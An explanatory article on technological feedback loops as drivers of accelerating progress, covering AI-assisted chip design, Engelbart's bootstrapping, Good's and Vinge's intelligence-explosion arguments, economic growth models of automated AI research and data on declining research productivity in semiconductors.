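# Feedback loops in computing, networks and human enhancement as drivers of accelerating technological progress

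## The idea that better tools for thinking help to build better ones

In a technological feedback loop, a technology helps people build its next generation. The standard example is computers, which engineers use to design the chips for newer computers. Since the 1960s, some writers have argued that the same could happen with computer networks, devices that link brains to computers, and biological methods of raising human intelligence, and that one or more of these loops could dramatically speed up technological progress. Others accept that the loops exist but expect them to do little more than keep progress going, because each round of improvement is harder than the last.

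A chip is a piece of silicon carrying up to billions of tiny switches that together store data and do arithmetic. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that people wrote by hand. During training, a computer sets those numbers by running the model on huge quantities of examples or practice tasks and repeatedly adjusting the numbers slightly to improve the model's answers. Compute is the amount of computation available for training, testing or running AI models. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute developers need to reach a given level of AI capability, and they can improve it by finding better training methods.

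### One turn of the loop

In July 2026 Nvidia said that its engineers were designing its next graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that run most AI training by doing many calculations at once) with software running on its Vera processor. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026) reports a gain of 1.5 times for two of the design programs, Jasper and VCS. Jasper checks by mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, and VCS simulates the chip's logic before it is manufactured.

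Each turn of the loop begins when a faster processor lets engineers get more done in a week. Their research then yields a design. According to the trade site ChannelLife, they settle the chip's architecture, write out its behaviour in a precise code, and then simulate and verify it. A factory then builds the chip, the company tests it, and customers buy it, install it and adapt their software to it. Those customers include the people who will design the next chip. The loop also involves AI, since Nvidia trains AI systems on its GPUs and uses those systems to help design later GPUs. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, each generation both speeds up the design of the next and suits the design tools better.

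Cycle time is the time from using one generation of a tool to using the next. Roach (2026), in *This is how AI should be used*, reports that OpenAI halved the typical development time when it used AI to help design its Jalapeño chip. But development is only part of the cycle, because a factory still has to make the chips and data centres have to install them.

A slow step that limits the whole process, however fast the other steps become, is a bottleneck. Nvidia has cut one design task from ten months' work by eight engineers to a single night, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*, but verification remains one of the longest stages, and AI cannot yet take charge of all of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a generation of chips takes 30 months: 10 for the task that AI has taken over, 8 for verification and 12 for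 manufacturing and installation. Doing the first task overnight shortens the cycle to about 20 months. Making that task some 300 times faster therefore makes the whole cycle only 1.5 times faster, and speeding it up further cannot bring the cycle below 20 months.

Loop strength is how much an improvement in one generation speeds up improvement in the next. Diminishing returns work against it, because each further improvement tends to need more research than the last. Economists write the size of this effect as β (beta) in their growth models. To see how the two interact, suppose a fixed team of engineers needs 24 months to double the speed of a chip, and the faster chip lets the same team do research 1.4 times as fast.

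- If the next doubling needs 1.4 times as much research as the last, it takes 24 months again, and so does every doubling after it.
- If it needs twice as much research, it takes about 34 months, and the one after that 49. Progress slows, even though every generation of chips really does help to design the next.
- If it needs only 1.2 times as much, it takes about 21 months, then 18, then 15, and the whole infinite series of doublings fits into 14 years.

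Only the last case is self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate rises as the technology improves, with no increase in outside inputs such as human researchers. The middle case can look healthier than it is. A company could keep to its 24-month schedule by employing 1.43 times as many engineers for each new generation, and the problem would not be visible in its sales. But its research productivity, the rate of technical improvement divided by the research effort spent on it, would fall by almost a third every two years.

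### Steady, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Steady growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate. Hyperbolic growth has a percentage rate that keeps rising, and its equation reaches infinity at a finite date. The table shows three imaginary technologies that all start at 100 and reach 200 after two years.

| Year | Steady | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
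|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 141 | 133 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 250 | 283 | 400 |
| 3.5 | 275 | 336 | 800 |
| 4 | 300 | 400 | no finite value |

After one year the hyperbolic technology is in last place, and after two years the three cannot be ranked by level. This makes it hard to forecast from a short run of data, since the curves separate clearly only after rapid growth has begun.

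The equation X′ = gX^φ covers all three columns of the table. Sandberg discusses it in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a review written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. X is the level of knowledge or technology, X′ is how fast it grows, g is a constant, and φ (phi) expresses how far the existing level feeds its own growth. Growth is steady when φ is 0, exponential when φ is 1, and hyperbolic when φ is above 1; the last column uses 2. No real quantity becomes infinite, but in Sandberg's view such an equation can still accurately describe the approach to a sharp change, until something left out of the model takes over.

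### Engelbart's bootstrapping

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, proposed an early and unusually practical plan for running a loop on purpose. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), his report for the US Air Force, treated a person's ability to solve problems as the product of a system made up of the trained person, artifacts, language and methods of work. Engelbart thought that engineers could redesign most of that system, and that the quickest way to begin was with a computer with a screen, serving one person minute by minute. He was proposing what later writers call intelligence amplification, which means using tools, implants or biology to raise what people can do mentally, rather than building separate artificial minds.

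Engelbart's strategy was to take the quickest gains first and use them to pursue the next ones. He therefore wanted to augment computer programmers before architects or diplomats, and gave nine reasons. Most were matters of convenience, such as how easy it is to tell whether a program works. The ninth was that augmentation research consists largely of programming, so a laboratory that made programmers more effective would make itself more effective. Engelbart called this feedback loop the "regenerative" feature of the plan, and proposed letting a group of four to six people build tools for whatever programming their own research required. He expected any real progress to be obvious without elaborate measurement, and thought more careful science would not be necessary for the first year or so.

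Thirty years later, Engelbart (1992) described the scheme in more general terms in *Toward High-Performance Organizations*. An organisation's A activity is its ordinary work, its B activity improves how it does that work, and its C activity improves how it does B. Money spent on A buys a one-time boost. Money spent on B raises the rate at which A improves, and money spent on C raises the rate at which that rate can increase. *Doug Engelbart’s Design for Knowledge-Based Organizations* (1992), which draws on an interview by Patricia Seybold, sums up bootstrapping as "getting better at getting better".

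Growth compounds in Engelbart's scheme because B and C also use their own products, so better methods of improvement are applied directly to the search for better methods. The three levels alone do not produce runaway growth, because a single investment in C gives A a constant acceleration, like that of a falling stone, and the percentage growth rate then eventually declines.

Engelbart's team tried to put this idea into practice. At a demonstration in San Francisco in 1968, it showed about a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before most of them would see such things again. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. In *Friendly Teams*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson considers this about as good a test of a self-improving team as history offers, and notes that the tools did not seem to have made the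 team radically productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which build up across a large community of makers and users. In the earlier *Self-Augmetatation Teams*, Hanson (1996) had blamed the group's inward focus, which made it hard to produce things useful to outsiders.

This is one case, and Hanson's judgement of the team's productivity is an impression, not a measurement. The laboratory also lost its funding, so its record does not show what it would have done with more money. Still, the ideas did spread, through many firms over decades. If Hanson is right about the small insights, the feedback loop in computing tools is real but runs through the whole industry, and each cycle includes the years other people take to adopt and rework an invention.

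### Good's machine and Vinge's four routes

In Engelbart's loop a human being always does the thinking, but the British statistician I. J. Good considered what would happen if a machine did it. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, records that Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that Good described the mechanism in 1959. Good's famous statement of the idea appeared in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), a paper mostly about how brains might work and how a machine with "vast artificial neural circuitry" might imitate them.

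In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers takes one paragraph by Good as the basic argument for an intelligence explosion. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

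Good's premises establish that the loop would close, with no human designer left inside it, but they do not establish how strong it would be, so his word "unquestionably" is not justified. A machine could be better than every human engineer and still need ten years to design a successor that was 2% better, and the successor might need twenty. Yudkowsky, who finds Good's argument persuasive, recasts it as a problem about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. That is close to a question about loop strength and diminishing returns, and answering it requires a kind of evidence that Good did not have.

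The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge widened the argument beyond AI. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, an essay first presented at a NASA symposium, named four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

- computers that are themselves superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as an intelligent whole;
- interfaces between computers and people so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
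- biological methods of improving the human intellect.

Vinge argued that once such intelligence existed, it would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. He took the second and third routes seriously as intelligence amplification, and thought them probably easier than pure AI because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in human beings. He estimated that a brain-computer interface (a device that reads signals from the brain or writes signals to it) carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help people who have had strokes, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second if anyone could place the electrodes precisely enough.

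Vinge observed that the first three routes depend on improvements in computer hardware. Because hardware had improved steadily, he expected the event within thirty years, between 2005 and 2030. Faster chips help AI, networks and interfaces, and a stall in chips would hold all three back. The biological route has its own cycle time. A drug that sharpened thinking could reach working scientists soon after its approval, but a genetic change in an embryo would add nothing to research for about twenty-five years, until the child had grown up and trained.

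Vinge also described how this feedback loop could fail. If people proved unable to automate the design work that further hardware improvement required, hardware performance would level off, leaving the world with very powerful computers and no way to improve them further. In a conference talk, Vinge (2005) half-jokingly proposed that the maximum possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware effectiveness. Each doubling of hardware effectiveness would then add the same fixed amount to that maximum, so a thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings, would bring only ten times the benefit of the first doubling. Software would eventually become inadequate for radical hardware research, and the loop would weaken with each cycle.

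### Three claims that often run together

Vinge called the event "the Singularity", and the word soon acquired too many meanings to be clear. Sandberg counts nine, including a horizon beyond which nobody can predict anything and literally infinite progress, which few if any people believe in. Three of the nine directly concern feedback loops.

Accelerating change is the claim that technology grows exponentially or faster, whatever the cause. Its best-known proponent is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose equations give a particular version of it. The term applies even to a technology whose percentage growth rate never changes, because such growth is exponential.

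The idea of self-improving technology is a causal claim that better technology helps people develop new technology faster. Nvidia's use of its own processors is an example. The claim can hold even while progress slows, as in the calculation where every chip helped but each doubling still took longer than the last. Progress can also accelerate without this feedback if governments and companies pay for more researchers each year.

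The intelligence explosion hypothesis is the much stronger claim that smarter systems will improve themselves and produce still smarter ones in a strong feedback loop. It requires machines or enhanced people that can do the research, and returns on that research that do not shrink faster than ability grows. Long-run statistics on computing speed are mainly evidence about accelerating change, while an experiment in which engineers work faster with an AI assistant is evidence about self-improving technology. Strong evidence for an intelligence explosion would be a rate of improvement that kept rising over several generations of systems while the number of human researchers stayed flat.

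## Growth models: when a feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

A growth model is an equation for how fast a technology improves, given how good it already is and who is working on it. The results of such models range from a singularity (a date at which the equation gives an infinite value) within five years to progress that slows down forever. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about the rising difficulty of research and the work that machines cannot do.

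### Computers that do the research

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) proposed one of the simplest models in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He assumed that V = exp(W), where W is the world's knowledge and V is the speed of computers, so each equal addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor. If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady rate, W rises in a straight line and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the doubling of computing power roughly every two years.

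Suppose that computers do all the research, at a rate proportional to their speed. Then dW/dt = V, and the solution is V = −1/t, where t is negative and rises towards zero. Speed is 1 at t = −1, 10 at t = −0.1, 100 at t = −0.01, and infinite at t = 0.

Moravec thought the most realistic model was a mixture in which computers contribute while people continue at their old steady rate, so dW/dt = 1 + V. The growth rate of computer speed is also 1 + V. While V is tiny, this looks just like Moore's law. When computers contribute a tenth as much as people do, speed grows only 10% faster. When the two contributions are equal, it grows twice as fast, and the singularity is exactly one ordinary doubling time away. If the ordinary doubling time is two years, the 10% stage comes about seven years before the singularity, so almost all of the visible acceleration happens in the last few years.

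Moravec considered V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". He had been thinking of independent inventions whose benefits multiply, such as a better sorting method and a denser circuit. But new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching a growing stock of knowledge takes more computing. He therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and speed. If speed is proportional to knowledge (V = W), growth is exponential. If the number of computers also rises in proportion to knowledge, total computing power is V = W², and the model again produces a singularity.

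Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the boundary between these cases. The equation dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), starting from x = 1, has the solution x = (n/(n−t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. Any exponent above 1 therefore produces a singularity, but it may be very distant. The table applies the formula to a technology that would double every two years if its initial growth rate stayed constant.

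| Exponent | n | Years until the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 5.8 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 29 |
| 1.01 | 100 | 289 |

An exponent of 1.01 is almost impossible to distinguish from 1 in real data, and the difference hardly matters for a century or more. Moravec also found equations on the border between growth that stays finite and growth that reaches a singularity. With dx/dt = x(1 + log x), growth is doubly exponential, meaning the percentage growth rate rises exponentially, but x is finite at every date. If the factor in brackets is squared, x becomes infinite at a finite date.

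Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, preferred this middle ground. In his basic model, computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so both grow exponentially. He then assumed that the resources society devotes to computing also grow exponentially, which makes knowledge grow doubly exponentially. Sandberg questions why those resources would grow at a fixed rate of their own, since knowledge presumably makes an economy richer. If knowledge feeds back into resources at all, Kurzweil's equations also reach a singularity. If it does not, the acceleration depends on outside funding and is not self-sustaining.

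Kurzweil also derived the double exponential from the value of networks. He argued that a network with n users has a total value proportional to n log n, because each user gains from every increase in size but gains less than twice as much when the network doubles. Putting this into the growth equation gives a double exponential without any outside resources. He rejected faster growth because he found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world of finite matter and energy, but that objection rules out only the final approach to infinity.

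### Solomonoff's model with numbers

*The time scale of artificial intelligence*, an earlier paper by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985), considered what would happen after machines approached human ability at solving problems. A trained machine can be copied, so the high cost of the first one matters less with each copy.

In Sandberg's statement of the model, C is the effective size of the computer science community, counting people and AI together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Spending on AI is a constant, R. AI researchers join the community at the rate R times x, and the time x takes to double is inversely proportional to C. Both C and x start at 1, with a doubling time of four years. Together these rules give

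dC/dt = A(C² − 1)/2 + R, where A = (log 2)/4, or about 0.173.

When R is 1, the first year's spending buys as much AI labour, at starting prices, as the whole human community provides. Integrating the equation from C = 1 to infinity gives a singularity in about 4.5 years. The wait is about 11 years when R is 0.1 and 21 years when R is 0.01. (Sandberg prints slightly higher values of 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51.) Cutting the budget by 99% therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

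The feedback makes a very large difference. If AI researchers did nothing to improve computers, and x doubled every four years, the community in the best-funded case would be about eight times its original size after 4.5 years. But the model also assumes that twice as many researchers will always halve the doubling time, however advanced computers become. In fact, the chip industry has needed more research for each successive doubling.

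### Why better machines can still mean slower progress

Modern models give that difficulty its own term. Most build on work by the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 proposed a theory of growth in which ideas get harder to find. In its simplest form, for a fixed group of researchers,

dS/dt = S^(1−β).

S is the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of AI software. The equation is the same growth equation as in the previous section, with the exponent φ written as 1 − β. When β is zero, growth is exponential. When β is positive, each doubling of S takes 2^β times as long as the one before, which is 15% longer for β = 0.2, twice as long for β = 1, and 8.6 times as long for β = 3.1.

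Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has a gap, because every generation can be better than the last while growth slows. With a positive β, S rises forever, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

Automation works in the opposite direction. Suppose that AI does a share f of the research, and that software twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI workers. In the standard version of the model, total research effort then rises in proportion to S^f, so

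dS/dt = S^f × S^(1−β) = S^(1+f−β).

The share f adds to the exponent. Each doubling takes 2^(β−f) times as long as the last, and growth explodes only if f exceeds β. In the earlier example, each doubling in chip speed let engineers work 1.4 times as fast, which corresponds to an f of about 0.5. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the last only if β is below 0.5.

For Good's machine, which does all the research itself, f is 1. Even then, growth explodes only if β is below 1. Duplicated effort makes this condition stricter, since two researchers working at the same time rarely achieve twice as much as one.

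Ord's criticism in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is that when S measures efficiency, the amount of AI labour explodes, but nothing in the equation makes any single AI system more intelligent. He regards such models as a kind of lower bound, because a developer could also use that labour to make its systems smarter. They still do not properly model Good's own scenario.

### Software, hardware and the rest of the economy

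A technology too weak to accelerate alone may do so with help from another. Suppose that better hardware raises the pace of software research by a power a, and better software raises the pace of hardware research by a power b:

dS/dt = H^a × S^(1−β_S) and dH/dt = S^b × H^(1−β_H).

On a steady path, 1% growth in hardware supports a/β_S per cent growth in software, which supports b/β_H times as much growth in hardware. One trip round the loop multiplies growth by ab/(β_S β_H), so growth explodes if the product of the two spillovers, ab, exceeds the product of the two β values, β_S β_H. For example, if β is 1 for software and 0.2 for hardware, and we use made-up spillovers of 0.5 in each direction, then ab is 0.25 and β_S β_H is 0.2. The two fields together accelerate, although each would slow down by itself.

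Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this to any number of research fields and the economy that funds them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the general condition. They use a matrix that shows how much a 1% improvement in each technology or stock of equipment speeds up the growth of every other. Growth accelerates by itself if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is above 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which the whole network multiplies a balanced set of improvements, so it has the same role as the exponent in the one-technology equation.

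For the case that Davidson and colleagues study, a simplified version of the condition is a sum:

f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/β_A + f_Y > 1.

The letters stand for software research (S), hardware research (H), general research that makes the economy more productive (A), and ordinary production (Y). Each f is the share of that type of work that AI does. A 1% increase in AI labour raises software efficiency by f_S/β_S per cent and hardware quality by f_H/β_H per cent, and both create more AI labour. It also raises economic output, through general research and directly through production, and the extra output buys more chips. If these effects together add more than 1% to AI labour, growth in AI labour accelerates.

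Davidson and colleagues use a β of 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research. The hardware value comes from decades of data on chips and research spending.

| Where AI does a share f of the work | Left side of the condition | Threshold for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research only | 5f | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 6f | 17% |
| All research and production | about 7.3f | 13% |

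The last threshold is just under 14% by the simplified sum, while Davidson and colleagues put it at 13%. Hardware contributes the most in all three rows. Its low β means that an hour of chip research has continued to yield far more progress than an hour of research in general, so an hour of AI labour adds the most in hardware.

In their simulation, which they fitted to recent trends in AI progress, AI does all of the software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity within six years. The 5% matters because software contributes exactly 1 to the sum, which alone would give steady exponential growth, and the other sectors add about 0.3. The result is sensitive to β for software. If it were 1.5 instead of 1, the total would be about 0.98, and there would be no singularity.

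### The work that machines cannot do

Thresholds as low as 13% deserve suspicion because they depend on the generous assumption that more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. A machine that makes free left shoes adds no pairs once the right shoes run out. Research may be limited in the same way if AI can write unlimited code but people still have to choose the experiments.

The baseline model of Davidson and colleagues assumes that inputs substitute for one another fairly easily. If AI does half of the research, four times as much AI labour doubles output, sixteen times as much quadruples it, and output can keep growing without limit as AI labour increases. If the inputs were instead needed in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, free AI labour on half the tasks could at most double output, because people would move to the other half and do it twice as fast.

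Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI automates further tasks fast enough. The limit set by human work rises as the share of tasks left to humans shrinks. In the shoe case, free AI labour allows a tenfold gain if it covers 90% of the tasks and a hundredfold gain if it covers 99%. Progress therefore depends heavily on how quickly AI takes over new tasks, which cannot be determined from the share it does today.

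*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this idea to AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does per unit of compute. The model treats tasks as partly complementary. With the paper's central value for how well tasks substitute for one another, free AI labour could multiply research about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90%.

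In this model, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. If only efficiency improves, progress is still limited by the tasks only people can do, while improving only capability spreads a fixed amount of compute over more and more tasks. AI never has to take over every task, as long as the share left to people keeps shrinking quickly.

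Tadepalli measures each return as the number of times a quantity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so the threshold is 1. He estimates capability from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI model completes half the time. The return on capability is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). The return on efficiency, based on published estimates of algorithmic progress, is 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52). When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 49% of the draws produced an explosion. That share rose from zero in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

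These odds are about even, but Tadepalli counts the compute that runs AI researchers and not the compute they would need for experiments and for training new models. He also assumes that each percentage gain in technology will keep shrinking the human share by the same percentage, although the last few tasks could be much harder to hand over to AI.

Cunningham and colleagues use the term "growth spurt" for acceleration that is real but temporary. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI helps to improve only one of them. Cutting that process's computing use a hundredfold roughly halves the total, after which even infinite improvement would save almost nothing more. Some processes also have a low ceiling. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Engineers might see several quarters of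 accelerating progress before either limit became obvious. The same group roughly estimates that today's AI feedback loop is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration.

### Why the cycle time matters

In all the equations above, an improvement helps further research as soon as it exists. Real improvements take effect only after a model finishes training or a factory makes the chips. Ord shows that this delay changes the mathematics of growth as well as its timing.

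In continuous time, a quantity x that starts at 1 and follows the equation dx/dt = x² becomes infinite after one year. If the improvement instead arrives in yearly steps, each adding x² to x, the sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. The growth rate still rises every year, but x is finite at every date. Ord proves that no loop with a minimum cycle time can reach a singularity, because only a finite number of cycles fits into any finite period and each cycle adds a finite amount.

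A singularity therefore requires the cycle time to shrink quickly towards zero. Ord takes an example from Solomonoff's work, in which AI does the research behind Moore's law and each doubling of computer speed makes the AI researchers twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if cycle times fell as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a thousand cycles would take about 7.5 times as long as the first, a million would take about 14.4 times as long, and the total time would grow without limit.

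Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycle times can fall all the way towards zero. A new scaffold (the software around an AI model that gives it tools and instructions) may take seconds to write, but it is only a small part of what makes AI better at research. A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. He finds it quite plausible that the growth rate will climb as AI takes over more of the research and the cycle shortens. Once the cycle time reaches its minimum, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, until the technology approaches some upper limit and levels off.

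On this view, the equations that give Davidson and colleagues a singularity in six years must have stopped applying by then. A rising growth rate is also weaker evidence for a singularity than it seems. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by 10 percentage points each month, the growth would be dramatic but would never lead to a singularity.

Once a feedback loop crosses the threshold for growth, its speed depends on its cycle time as well as its multiplication factor. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes an example from physics, the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, just enough for the reaction to grow. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them, so its intensity doubled only every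 two minutes. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had reached the same factor on their own, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky does not offer this example as evidence about AI.

### Three loops with different delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three ways AI could improve AI and sorts them by their delays. In the software loop, AI develops better training methods and other software. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories.

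The table's last column gives Forethought's estimate of how far each loop could raise effective compute (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency) before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | Main delay | Odds that it accelerates alone | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about three months to train a new model | 50% | about a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | many months to adapt factories and make chips | 65% | about a millionfold |
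| Chip production | years to build new factories | 80% | about a hundred-thousandfold on Earth |

The loops with the longest delays are also the most likely to accelerate. Robots that build robots are the clearest case, because twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, and any improvement in their design adds to that growth. Acceleration is most doubtful in software, but AI will probably take over that loop first because all of the work is virtual and AI companies own the data needed.

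The companion note, Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), gives the reasoning behind the odds. It uses r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. Suppose r is 2 and a tenth of the output goes back in as input. If 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, input grows by 1%. At 400 units of input, output is 80 and input grows by 2%. At 800 units, output is 320 and input grows by 4%.

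In the simplest case r is 1 divided by β, so a β of 0.2 for hardware gives an r of 5. Forethought also starts from 5 for chip technology. It lowers this to 3 because thinking is only part of hardware research, then doubles it to 6 because better chips allow smarter AI as well as more of it. It then reduces r again, to a value "comfortably above 1", because research is getting harder and current chip designs are near their limits. For software, the central estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Most of these adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and Forethought calls its numbers very rough.

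When loops run together, Forethought adds their values of r. Davidson and colleagues use the same sum in the special case where AI does all the research. Forethought estimates a 75% chance that software and chip technology together would accelerate, and a 90% chance for all three loops together. If the software and chip technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate on its own would be about 82%. Forethought's 75% is lower because it thinks the loops would succeed or fail together. For example, all of them would be weaker if extra intelligence turned out to be of little use in research.

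The odds also exclude regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so Forethought's overall chance of acceleration is lower. Acceleration need not be sudden. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the software and chip technology loops are too weak to cause an explosion by themselves, and an explosion involving all three loops begins at about the pace of 2020–2024 and speeds up over time. In another, software improves rapidly by a factor of about a thousand and then slows, and the hardware loops drive progress later.

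### Improvements that pass between organisations

Most of these models treat AI research as if a single laboratory did all of it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, allows for several organisations that learn from one another. For a single organisation he defines a reproduction number, similar to the one that epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χa/σ.

Here, a is how much a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next model, and σ (sigma) is how quickly research gets harder. Each small improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation when R is above 1, but the effects of an improvement die away when R is below 1.

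More money or computing power can speed up progress without changing R, so fast progress alone does not show that a loop is amplifying itself. The delay between generations limits how quickly a loop can amplify an improvement. If R is 1.5 and the delay is six months, an improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, however many researchers the organisation has.

Improvements can spread between organisations. In an invented example with two laboratories, an improvement worth 1 unit in either one leads to another worth 0.7 in that laboratory's next generation and one worth 0.4 in the other laboratory. The total is 1.1 after one generation and 1.21 after two, and it continues to grow by 10% each time. The field as a whole amplifies its own progress, although the effects would fade in either laboratory alone. Burtsev's general test is again whether the dominant eigenvalue of a matrix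 exceeds 1, but his matrix represents organisations, while the one used by Davidson and colleagues represents research fields.

This gives a mathematical form to Hanson's explanation that Engelbart's small team did not take off because useful tools depend on insights from a large community. It also means that a company could measure its own feedback loop accurately, find it too weak to sustain acceleration, and still belong to an accelerating industry.

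Burtsev compares how long the transition from human-level AI to AI far beyond it would take in three hypothetical scenarios. With closed laboratories that share little, it takes about 6.1 years. With rival international blocs that spend more but exchange less readily, it takes about 4.5 years. With an open field in which every organisation is individually below the threshold, it takes 2.8 years, even though research effort is a fifth lower than among the closed laboratories.

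Feedback loops can speed up progress even when they stay below the threshold. In a separate set of runs for a single organisation, Burtsev's baseline without feedback takes 24 years to reach human-level AI and 96 years to reach the higher level. A weak loop, with R below 1 throughout, brings the first date forward by less than three years and the second by about 22. A very strong loop cuts the interval between the two levels from 72 years to less than six months.

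Burtsev chose all these parameters to illustrate the mechanisms, and nobody has measured a, χ or σ directly. Different values could change the ranking of open and closed research. The basic result about shared improvements is more secure, because it follows from the structure of the network and requires only that enough useful knowledge passes between organisations.

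## Long-run statistics on computing, research effort and growth

Economists have estimated β, the measure of diminishing returns in the growth models, for several technologies. Computer chips have one of the best data records. The number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) examined how much research it took to sustain that trend.

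### Eighteen times the research for the same growth

According to the working paper version (2017), the team added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment from 1971 to 2014. Conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung also do research on other things, so the team used their patents to estimate how much of their spending went on chips. It then divided the total by the average income of men with a university degree to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. This number is not a headcount, because some of the money paid for equipment and materials.

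By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold while chips kept improving at about the same rate. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. If it had stayed constant, chips would have been improving 18 times as fast by the end of the period.

The size of the increase depends on which research is counted. The last column of the table gives β, the annual fall in research productivity divided by the growth rate of transistor counts.

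| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Implied β |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 0.19 |
| Each company's spending, scaled by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 0.14 |
| Broad measure, with half weight for conglomerates and memory makers | 26-fold | 0.22 |
| Intel only, scaled by patents | 347-fold | 0.39 |

The Intel figure mostly reflects the growth of a young company, which did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. The other three estimates are fairly close together.

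It may seem odd that a field whose research productivity fell 18-fold has a β of only about 0.2. The reason is that chips improved so much in the meantime. The 43 years contain about 21.5 doublings of the transistor count, but research effort doubled only about 4.2 times. Each doubling of the transistor count therefore needed about 14% more research than the last, and 14% compounded over 21.5 doublings comes to roughly 18-fold. In annual terms, research productivity fell by about 7% a year while transistor counts grew by 35%, and 7 divided by 35 is 0.2. (The 35% is a continuously compounded rate, equal to 41% from one year to the next.)

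For the US economy as a whole, research productivity fell more slowly, by about 5% a year. But technology improved by only about 1.5% a year, so β is above 3. Bloom and colleagues put β between 3.7 and 7.2 for corn, soybeans and wheat. Chips have the mildest diminishing returns of any field they studied, except on one of two measures for cotton, where research productivity rose. In their view, research productivity in chips fell so fast because demand for better chips was strong enough to justify an enormous expansion of research.

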